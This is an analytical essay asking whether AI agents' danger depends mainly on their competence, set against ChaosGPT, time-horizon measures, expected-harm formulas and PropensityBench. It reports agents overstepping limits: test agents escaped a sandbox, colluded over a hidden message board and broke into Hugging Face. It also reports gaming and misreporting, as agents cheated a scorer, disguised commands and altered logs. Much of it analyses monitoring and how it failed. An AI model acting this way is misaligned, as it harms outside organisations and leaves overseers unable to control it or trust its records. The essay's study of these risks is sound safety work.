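# Does the danger of an AI agent depend mainly on its competence?

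## The claim and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, search records and run experiments. Many people think these agents do little serious harm mainly because they are not yet good enough at long, difficult tasks. If they are right, greater skill alone could make agents dangerous.

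An experiment from April 2023 illustrates the idea. A user of Auto-GPT, a free program that turns OpenAI's language models into agents, set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, settled on the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It also enlisted a second agent to research weapons. When that agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT planned to deceive it, but the plan failed and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. Its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

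Lack of skill looks like the main reason ChaosGPT was harmless. Its goals were as bad as the user could make them, and it did pursue them, although The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* notes that its scheme for manipulating people stayed within the law. It also had little supervision, since the user ran it in "continuous" mode, in which the program goes from step to step until it finishes. Lack of access, a separate obstacle from lack of skill, explains part of the outcome. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that ChaosGPT lacked "both the intelligence and the means" to operate dangerous weapons. But ChaosGPT could browse the web, save files, communicate with other agents and execute code, and a skilled human intruder can do real damage with those tools. One stunt can't prove that skill was the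 larger obstacle. Testing that would require giving the same order and tools to a far better model.

### How an agent works

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a plan and names the next action, such as a web search. The harness performs the search, adds the results to the record and sends it back to the model, which names another action. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. An agent told to book a table for six on Friday might look up restaurants, find the first one full, try another, fill in the form and check the inbox for a confirmation, all without needing a person's approval.

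*Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a forum post from the same period as ChaosGPT, describes this as a recursive loop in which the model breaks a goal into subtasks and then works on them. The loop worked badly in 2023. The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *On AutoGPT* that AutoGPT got distracted, went in circles and left things half-finished. He called it harmless "for now", but expected it to improve quickly.

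### From Hawking to language-model agents

The idea that competence is the danger is older than agents of this kind. In 2015 a teacher of AI asked the physicist Stephen Hawking on Reddit what to tell students who had picked up the notion of "evil AI" from the press. The teacher thought AI was dangerous in the same way as any complex code that people do not fully understand, because it can behave unpredictably in unusual cases. Hawking replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," as reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). He then compared humanity to ants whose hill stands where an engineer, who does not hate ants, means to build a reservoir. He reused the passage almost word for word in his last writings, excerpted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

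Hawking's famous sentence is incomplete without the next one, in which he says that an AI extremely good at accomplishing its goals means trouble if those goals differ from ours. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* also combines bad goals with the competence to achieve them. It treats this as one of the most common arguments that superhuman AI threatens human existence, and rates the argument as suggestive but not watertight. When another questioner asked Hawking whether he meant current developments or something distant, he chose the distant one.

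Auto-GPT and similar agents made the question current. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) tested four simple agents on 12 tasks relevant to whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers did not think this gave good assurance about a next generation of models with, for example, 100 times the effective computing power, and they expected that further training of the existing models could already produce substantially more competent agents. A reader of *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* worried that somebody would write "ChaosGPT-5" in ten minutes and give it the same order as ChaosGPT.

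By 2026 the claim had a more exact form, called an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing whatever it might try. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, examined those in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February and March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether those agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models.

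### What competence is and what it is not

Competence is how well an agent achieves what it sets out to do. It comprises capability and reliability. Capability is what an agent can do at its best, with good prompting and tools. Reliability is how consistently it does what it is capable of, across repeated runs and changed conditions. For example, a bookkeeper may have the capability to close a company's annual accounts, given a quiet week and decent software. Her reliability is how consistently she does such work correctly, such as getting the monthly figures right in eleven months out of twelve. An owner who wonders whether this year's accounts will be correct is asking about her competence, which includes both.

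Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, draws the same distinction. It calls the model "highly capable, though not fully reliable" on a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. Whether capability or reliability matters more for danger depends on the situation. An agent that can retry an attack unnoticed needs only capability, because it has to succeed just once. If people will shut the agent down at its first visible mistake, it also needs reliability.

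Propensity, unlike skill, is how often an agent tries to do something harmful or forbidden when it has the chance. For the bookkeeper, it is how often she takes money when left alone with an open cash box. An agent may try because a user ordered it to, as with ChaosGPT, or because of misalignment, a difference between what the agent pursues and what its developer or user intends. One common form of misalignment is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing what was wanted. A bookkeeper who is paid by the invoice and splits each invoice into three is reward hacking.

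An agent's permissions are the tools, data, accounts and freedom from review that people give it. A bookkeeper's permissions, for example, might include the bank password and the right to make payments without a second signature. Safeguards are measures outside the agent that prevent, detect or limit harm, such as the bank's daily transfer limit and a yearly audit for the bookkeeper, or isolation from the internet, monitoring and human review for an AI agent.

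Competence is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. If a trainee correctly completes half of the jobs that take an experienced bookkeeper two hours, the trainee's horizon is two hours, however long the trainee spends on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and times them, then runs the agent on the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

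Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChaosGPT, three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Beyond that point, the measurement becomes less reliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours on a test suite in which only five of 228 tasks are that long. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs and extracted hidden solutions so often that its estimate ranges from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating.

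A horizon is a weaker guide to reliability than it seems. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that horizons are far shorter on real, messy work. This could make an agent less dangerous than its horizon suggests, because a real attack is messy work too, but an attacker can choose the parts of the attack that suit the agent.

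### Two kinds of expected harm

Harm from agents comes about in two ways, and competence acts differently on each.

Expected deliberate harm = number of runs × chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × harm per success

Expected accidental harm = number of runs × chance of a harmful error × harm per error

A run is one assignment from start to finish. An action is "deliberate" if the agent takes steps toward something harmful or forbidden, as ChaosGPT did; the term does not imply that the agent has an inner life. Anthropic's standard practice uses the core of the first formula. A model can cause harm by the routes Anthropic examines only if it attempts the harmful action and the action succeeds, so the company assesses the two chances separately. Its assessment leaves out honest mistakes, which belong in the second formula, and intentional misuse, which fits the first well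 enough because the user supplies the attempt. METR sorts its evidence in a similar way, into motive (whether agents might attempt harmful actions), means (what harmful actions they could take) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given safeguards).

In an invented example of the first formula, people start a million runs, an agent attempts something forbidden in one run out of 10,000, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. That makes 100 attempts and one success. If the success rate rises to one in two and nothing else changes, the same 100 attempts produce 50 successes, even though the agents are no more inclined to misbehave.

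In practice, the other factors would not stay fixed. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* describes three ways capability raises the risk, which together affect every factor in the first formula. Better agents are more useful, so people run them more and give them wider permissions, which raises the number of runs and the harm a successful attempt can do. Better agents are also more likely to get past safeguards and to exploit what they gain by doing so. Capability also raises the chance of an attempt, because the more a model can reason in ways its developers cannot read, the more likely serious misalignment is to develop and survive training undetected.

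That last effect is the least certain, because developers may also get better at training agents to behave. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but still rated the overall risk, though very low, as higher than for earlier models. These judgements are compatible because the model was significantly more capable than its predecessors and worked with more autonomy, so other factors could grow while the propensity shrank. The factors can also depend on each other. An agent that expects to get caught may hold back, and its low rate of attempts would then result from low competence and would not last if the agent became more competent. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models hold back for this reason.

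Greater competence can raise or lower the risk of accidents. A more reliable agent makes fewer harmful errors on any given task, but people respond by giving it harder tasks and checking less of its work. The harm from each error also depends on the agent's permissions. A mistaken deletion does no harm in a test folder but a great deal in a company's main database, and an agent far too weak to carry out an attack can still make that mistake.

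It is not always clear which of the two formulas a case falls under. Thing of Things' *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* points out that when a coding agent deletes important files or rewrites a test so that its program passes, it is often capable of doing otherwise. Training has taught it to make the tests pass, which is not always what the user wants. Such cases look like errors but belong under attempts. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if the agent became more skilled. True errors become rarer as the agent improves, while a habit that training has rewarded may become more effective.

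Because the factors multiply, none of them is the sole cause of danger, and an agent with a propensity of exactly zero would pose no risk of deliberate harm, however competent it was. The claim that danger depends *mainly* on competence is narrower than the claim that competence is the sole cause, and it has two parts. The first is that serious deliberate harm is rare at present more because of the low chance of success than because of good behaviour or good safeguards. The second is that, as agents improve, that chance will rise faster than propensity falls or safeguards tighten.

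## The argument that lack of skill keeps agents safe

The argument that agents do little harm because they are not good enough has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents sometimes attempt harmful or forbidden acts.
2. Most of these attempts have failed, or done little damage, because the agents lacked skill.
3. Today's propensity, permissions and safeguards would not contain the same attempts if agents made them skilfully.
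4. So greater skill alone would raise the danger.

Premise 2 is a claim about causes as well as outcomes. An attempt can fail because the agent was clumsy, because a firewall stopped it, or because the agent gave up when it noticed that the act was forbidden. Only failures caused by clumsiness support the argument, since a more skilled agent might still be stopped by the firewall or give up for the same reason.

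The conclusion can still be true if premise 2 becomes false. If agents start to succeed at serious attacks, lack of skill no longer keeps anyone safe, and the danger described in the argument has arrived. Premise 3 is the hardest to check because it concerns what would happen if agents were more skilled than they are. The best evidence comes from cases in which agents already had enough skill to get past the obstacles in their way, and some of these occurred in 2026.

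### What "mainly" can mean

People who make this argument often add that danger depends *mainly* on skill, which makes no sense for expected deliberate harm because that is a product of skill and other factors. The factors of a product don't each have a share of it, so a field's area can't be attributed mainly to its length or mainly to its width. Rent can be the main item in a household budget because a budget is a sum.

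The claim that danger depends mainly on skill could sensibly mean that skill varies most from case to case. In a group of fields that are all 20 metres wide, length explains all the differences in area, although each field's area still depends just as much on its width. Likewise, if all agents were equally unskilled and differed only in propensity, propensity would explain every difference in harm between them, even though low skill kept them all harmless.

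Another meaning is that skill is *changing* fastest. Growth in expected harm can be divided among its factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Suppose that in one year the success rate rises tenfold, the number of runs triples and propensity halves, while the harm per success stays the same. Expected harm then rises 15-fold (10 × 3 × ½). Skill contributes most to this rise, which in base-10 logarithms is 1.18: 1.00 from skill, 0.48 from the extra runs and −0.30 from better behaviour.

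"Mainly" could also mean that a change in skill would affect the harm more than a change in any other factor. Doubling any factor doubles the harm, so the comparison depends on how far each could realistically move. In the invented example earlier, one attempt in 100 succeeded, so perfect skill could raise the harm at most 100-fold. The agents attempted something forbidden in one run out of 10,000, so propensity could rise 10,000-fold. These limits are a poor guide to what will happen, though, because developers are trying to raise skill and lower propensity. A tenfold rise in the success rate would be a result of their work going well, while a tenfold rise in propensity would mean that something had gone wrong.

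The argument depends on this last meaning. Its conclusion is that an achievable rise in skill would make a tolerable risk intolerable if nothing else changed. This can hold even if skill doesn't explain why one of today's agents is more dangerous than another. The further prediction that agents *will* become dangerous also depends on which factor is changing fastest.

Neither claim implies that limiting an agent's skill is the best remedy. If better training makes the agent a hundred times less likely to attempt harm, that cancels a hundredfold rise in the success rate of its attempts.

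### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant to isolate the agents from the internet in virtual computers called sandboxes. It ran the tests without the full safeguards it uses for its public products because it wanted to know what the models could do at their best.

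METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days to study these events.

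In the attack, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

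Most of the agents that went looking for a way to cheat had an impossible task. ExploitGym includes, by mistake, some flaws that nobody can exploit. No model had solved 198 of the tasks. These made up only 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they inferred that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. METR concluded that most of the attacking agents wanted information about the scorer so they could fool it. OpenAI gives more weight to their search for ready-made solutions, though it also describes their concern with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the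 agents had obtained the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### Whether agents attempt forbidden acts

The July case supports premise 1, since many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task and carried on. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes one agent that noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its scope, then reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

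Critics disagree about how to interpret this. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and objects to talk of AI desires and AI civilisations. Its two writers, who come from environmental risk debates and claim no expertise in AI, add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

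Premise 1 is compatible with both objections because it requires neither malice nor will. The critics do have a point about the choice of remedy. If an agent breaks in because its training rewarded it for getting results by any route, there is no hidden hostile motive to uncover, and better training tasks and scoring may fix the problem.

The size of the propensity is harder to state, because the chance of an attempt depended heavily on the situation, and a single figure for "the model" would hide that variation. The agents on the message board were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, but more than half of the agents that found the board went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the chance of taking part could rise with the difficulty of the task and with the amount of reasoning an agent did. One agent stopped because it recognised that it should not attack a real company,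 then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the same board and refused to take part.

Incidents elsewhere support the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. These occurred in 10 of the runs (8%), so an agent that took one unsanctioned action tended to take another. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents it studied inside four AI companies plausibly had a motive, as well as the ability, to start a small rogue deployment.

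### What kept the damage small

Events in the spring fit premise 2 fairly well. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to get online through the package store, but failed and did no harm. By 26 May, other agents had got online through the same store, partly because agents had been leaving each other information there.

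That sequence also shows how failed attempts can be misread. An observer on 9 May could have concluded that the sandbox held, when the agent only lacked know-how that other agents soon found and shared. METR likewise found that in July the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The skill that matters for safety may therefore be the skill of a group, which tests of single agents will underestimate.

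The July attack did little lasting damage because of what the agents were trying to do, not because they lacked skill. They had full control of at least one of Hugging Face's machines, and an intruder who wanted to destroy things could have done far more with that. The agents were mostly trying to learn about a scorer. Axios describes one that stopped short of deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure, citing "huge ethical risks", but kept using its stolen access. Premise 2 is already out of date for this kind of attack.

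A defender of the premise could reply that the agents were still too clumsy for anything more ambitious. They got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. They tried to rewrite the records of their own past actions, but METR did not see them succeed in the week it studied. Lasting control of a company's computers would require much more than a few days of access. A defender who argues this way keeps only the narrower premise that lack of skill still protects against the *worst* outcomes, and gives up the claim that it keeps agents from serious harm in general.

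Greater skill could also have prevented some of the cheating and the attack on Hugging Face. Agents cheated mostly on tasks they could not solve. A more skilled agent would have solved some of the difficult ones honestly and had less reason to cheat. Other tasks were impossible, but a more competent agent might have recognised this sooner and reported it. The agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. If they had understood the scoring, they would probably have cheated quietly inside the sandbox instead. The argument simplifies by holding the number of attempts fixed as skill rises, when more skilled agents could have made either more or fewer.

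### What would have prevented it

With less skill, the agents would have stayed in the sandbox. They got out by finding flaws in the package store that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, and they got into Hugging Face by finding more flaws. OpenAI writes that it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. Weaker agents with the same inclinations would have failed, as the spreadsheet agent did on 8 May, and nobody outside the company would have heard of the attempt.

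A different propensity would also have prevented the break-in. The agents that read the message board and left had the same tools and much the same skill as those that stayed. An internal research model, which OpenAI called highly persistent, drove most of the attack. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the tests. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol in his summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Scale is only a rough guide to skill, and the share also depends on how many agents ran on each model. Even so, a twentyfold gap in activity between models of similar size suggests that the best agents differ more in other ways than in skill.

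After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions that OpenAI's customers get. If that holds up, changing the harness and instructions can reduce the danger as much as a hundredfold cut in skill, with very little effort.

This figure comes from OpenAI alone, in experiments that the technical report calls preliminary, and Greenblatt notes that the outside investigators had no mandate to examine how well safeguards work. If customers start a hundred times as many runs as a laboratory does in its tests, a hundredfold reduction per run also leaves the number of attempts the same as before.

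Tighter permissions would have been the most obvious way to stop the attack. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, asked why OpenAI had not used fully isolated machines. OpenAI had given agents access to the package store because some tasks required them to install software, and many agents shared one set of login details for it. These permissions traded some safety for usefulness, which looked reasonable only while nobody expected agents to attack the store. After the incident, OpenAI removed the store from that research environment.

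Monitoring is the remaining candidate. OpenAI runs automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, but had not connected them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI had already improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident.

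An alert also helps only if people act on it. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the store, staff found that agents had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the store and blocked the known routes. The tests resumed two days later, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

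Premise 3 is therefore only partly supported. The safeguards in place did not contain skilful agents, and partial repairs held for about a day. OpenAI had other safeguards that it had switched off or never connected, and these might well have contained the agents. The argument is strongest if "today's safeguards" means the ones companies actually use under time pressure, and much weaker if it means the ones they are able to use.

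Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside investigators think stronger security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

### Did only skill change?

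Since any of several changes would have prevented the break-in, it can't show that skill is special in that sense. It can still help show which factor was changing, and that evidence counts against a simple version of the argument. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the internal model and found that, as training went on, the model probed forbidden parts of its environment more often and its unauthorised messages to other agents became more serious. In some cases training had rewarded this behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and got full marks.

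So the same training raised both skill and propensity. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, stresses the change in propensity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She compares July with publicly known cases from six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or looked up an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents ran joint projects to deceive a scorer, and some risked failing their own task to help the others. She says propensity had jumped in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She also expects skill to keep rising extremely fast, and thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months.

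Cotra gives these as her personal views, and some of the items on her list are hard to attribute to ability or inclination alone. Cooperation among hundreds of agents takes both. Agents of 2023 might have been just as ready to collude, but ChaosGPT could not win over the one agent it had enlisted. When a behaviour first appears, nobody can tell from the behaviour alone whether the agents had become willing or merely able. To find out, researchers would need to give weaker and stronger models the same temptation.

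### When the test itself goes wrong

Some of the 2026 incidents began in faulty test environments. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. As at OpenAI, less skilled models would presumably have failed to break in. Correctly configured tests would have kept the models away from real organisations, however skilled they were. Models more inclined to check whether their targets were real might also have avoided the breaches, at least where there were signs they could have noticed.

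Such cases are hard to classify as deliberate or accidental harm. An agent that attacks a real company in the belief that it is a practice target has made an error, and does not count as having attempted anything forbidden. Skill at attacking makes an error about the target more harmful, even though errors are usually expected to become rarer with skill. This supports the argument's conclusion without relying on premise 1, because agents can become more dangerous through skill alone even if they never attempt anything they believe is forbidden.

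The incidents still matter even though people had made configuration errors. Organisations make such errors constantly, and agents encounter more of them as companies use agents more widely. A weak agent mostly fails to notice the security gaps these errors leave, whereas the July agents searched for gaps for days and told each other which ones they had found.

### Skorburg on the reliability gap

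In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Gus Skorburg (2026) defends a version of premise 2 based on reliability. He contrasts today's agents with Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo spent over a decade getting its cars to drive well in sunny suburbs with new roads, and extended their range as they proved reliable. By June 2026 they had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on the same roads. Language-model agents, by contrast, reached the public able to do many things but few of them reliably. Skorburg holds that this gap between range and reliability protects against a sudden AI takeover "for now, anyway".

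He draws on Nathan Witkin, who starts with an economic puzzle in Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*. Experiments find that AI speeds up individual work, yet it has almost no effect on the economy as a whole. Unreliability is a plausible explanation. If agents fail too often for companies to give them whole jobs, they may also fail too often to carry out a long and dangerous plan.

How much protection a lack of skill gives depends on whether every step of a plan must work or one successful attempt is enough. If a plan has 50 steps that must all work the first time, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the plan succeeds in about 8% of cases (0.95⁵⁰). Unreliability protects people well here. But if one success is enough and 700 agents try independently, each with a one in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50% (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰).

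The attack on Hugging Face was closer to the second pattern. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents for more than a week, so they could fail repeatedly without consequences, and they could all use whatever one of them discovered. Their attempts were not independent, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how agents that made many mistakes could still break into a well-defended company. A takeover looks more like the 50-step plan, because it would have to stay hidden for a long time and one obvious mistake could end it. Skorburg limits his claim to takeover, so the July attack does not refute it.

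He also expects the gap to close. He thinks most routes to reliable AI involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do, and he worries more about this slow rebuilding than about any rebellion. So he accepts that AI's lack of competence protects people from one danger, but he thinks what people do to overcome it is a greater danger.

Some sceptics do not rely on lack of skill. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued at times that something like human-level AI may already exist. Yet in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he calls the risk of human extinction from AI "a made-up risk" and ranks it with the arrival of hostile aliens. His comparison concerns extinction, so it has little bearing on whether more skilful agents would cause more incidents like the one in July.

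### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on safety by design

In 2023, soon after the first language-model agents appeared, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a more developed case against premise 3. They argued that such agents are safer by design than earlier AI systems because they store their goals and plans as sentences that people can read. If they are right, agents could become very skilled and still be fairly safe.

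They compare these agents with systems that learn purely from a numerical reward. Researchers once rewarded such a system for the height of the underside of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. A person can tell a language-model agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model has enough knowledge of the world to distinguish stacking from flipping. The agent also keeps its plans in a text file, so people or a simpler AI can spot a dangerous plan and stop it.

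To show how much this might matter, they adapted the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, would lead to catastrophe through loss of control. The estimate multiplies the probabilities of four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones having happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Modest revision | Large revision |
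|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that does not seek power is much harder to build than AGI that does | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Some AGI systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four together | about 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

The revised figures are meant as illustrations. The calculation has the same structure as the formula for deliberate harm. AGI is a premise of the whole estimate, so none of the revised steps concerns whether AGI will be skilled. The revisions reduce the risk only by lowering the propensity for harm and raising the chance of catching an agent in time.

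One reply is that a written instruction is only part of what an agent pursues. Developers also train the underlying model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and this can instil goals that appear in no instruction. In July, the agents in ExploitGym were instructed in plain language to use a specific flaw in a specific program. They understood the instruction, since they remarked that they were departing from it, but they pursued a passing score instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that plain-language goals would bypass reward hacking, but training can still produce it. Their Lego example assumes that an agent that understands what people want will do it.

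Another reply is that a model might pursue aims it never writes down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this unlikely, because the model would not know that its answers were steering an agent, and could maintain a secret plan over time only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it. But a capable model can often guess from its input that it is running inside an agent, particularly if developers have trained it as one. It may also not need to store a plan, if it would arrive at the same one each time it read the situation. The July agents reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them, and they were well aware that they were agents among other agents.

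The two philosophers also considered an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 explained their answers without mentioning the hint in the question that had influenced them. The philosophers could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4, and they argued that agents would not receive such biased questions. In July, however, agents received a constant stream of slanted messages from one another, which weakens the second point.

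The agents were fairly easy to understand. They wrote down what they were doing and why, including their doubts and their plans to deceive the scorer, and the investigators could reconstruct the attack largely from those records. OpenAI found that the models were highly explicit about their attempts at deception. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they go ahead, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that the company tried it on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested something similar, that GPT-4 could grade how dangerous a stronger model's plans were.

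However, the records were not entirely trustworthy. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had made it look as though they ran one command while they ran another. These attempts were small and obvious, and were aimed at the automatic scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its scorers and monitors rely on, but Cotra writes that the agents altered some of the logs the investigators were reading. Both can be true if OpenAI keeps more than one set of logs, but a reader who has only the altered set would be misled.

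Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggested that the safest way to make agents more useful might be to improve their memory and tools while keeping the underlying model at about the level of GPT-4, so that its reasoning would be less of a worry. This suggestion fits poorly with the rest of their argument, because it makes the agents' safety depend partly on the model's limited skill. Developers have instead made the models far stronger.

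## Whether more capable agents misbehave more or less often

If agents misbehaved less often as they became more skilled, stronger agents could be no more dangerous than weak ones. If they misbehaved more often, the danger would grow faster than skill alone suggests. Comparing the harm that weak and strong agents do doesn't show how often each tries to misbehave, because a weak agent that tries and fails may do as little damage as one that never tried. To measure the propensity to misbehave separately from skill, researchers need tests in which misbehaving takes no skill.

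### Handing the agent a dangerous tool

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives agents ready-made dangerous abilities. Each agent has a job in a simulated workplace, a task to finish and two tools, either of which would finish it. The instructions forbid one tool by name and describe the damage it would do. In one scenario, the forbidden tool gives the agent extra access rights so that it can read some computer logs. The forbidden tool needs no input, so any model that can call a tool can use it.

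Every call to the permitted tool returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool. It can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. Meanwhile, it receives up to 12 messages of growing urgency from increasingly senior people. The messages might stress a deadline, financial losses or the agent's possible replacement, or suggest that nobody is checking its work. A run lasts at most 156 turns and ends as soon as the agent uses the forbidden tool.

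The researchers wrote 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (agents copying themselves or gathering resources). They tested each scenario under each of six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests. A model's score is the share of tests in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point. The table gives the scores of six of the 12 models and the average of all 12.

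| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash looked as well behaved as Claude Sonnet 4, but under pressure it used the forbidden tool more than six times as often as Claude did. When the researchers gave the tool an innocent name but left its function and the warnings unchanged, o4-mini used it nearly four times as often. Much of o4-mini's restraint had therefore depended on the tool's alarming name. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these results. When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the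 models correctly said they were not in over 99% of cases.

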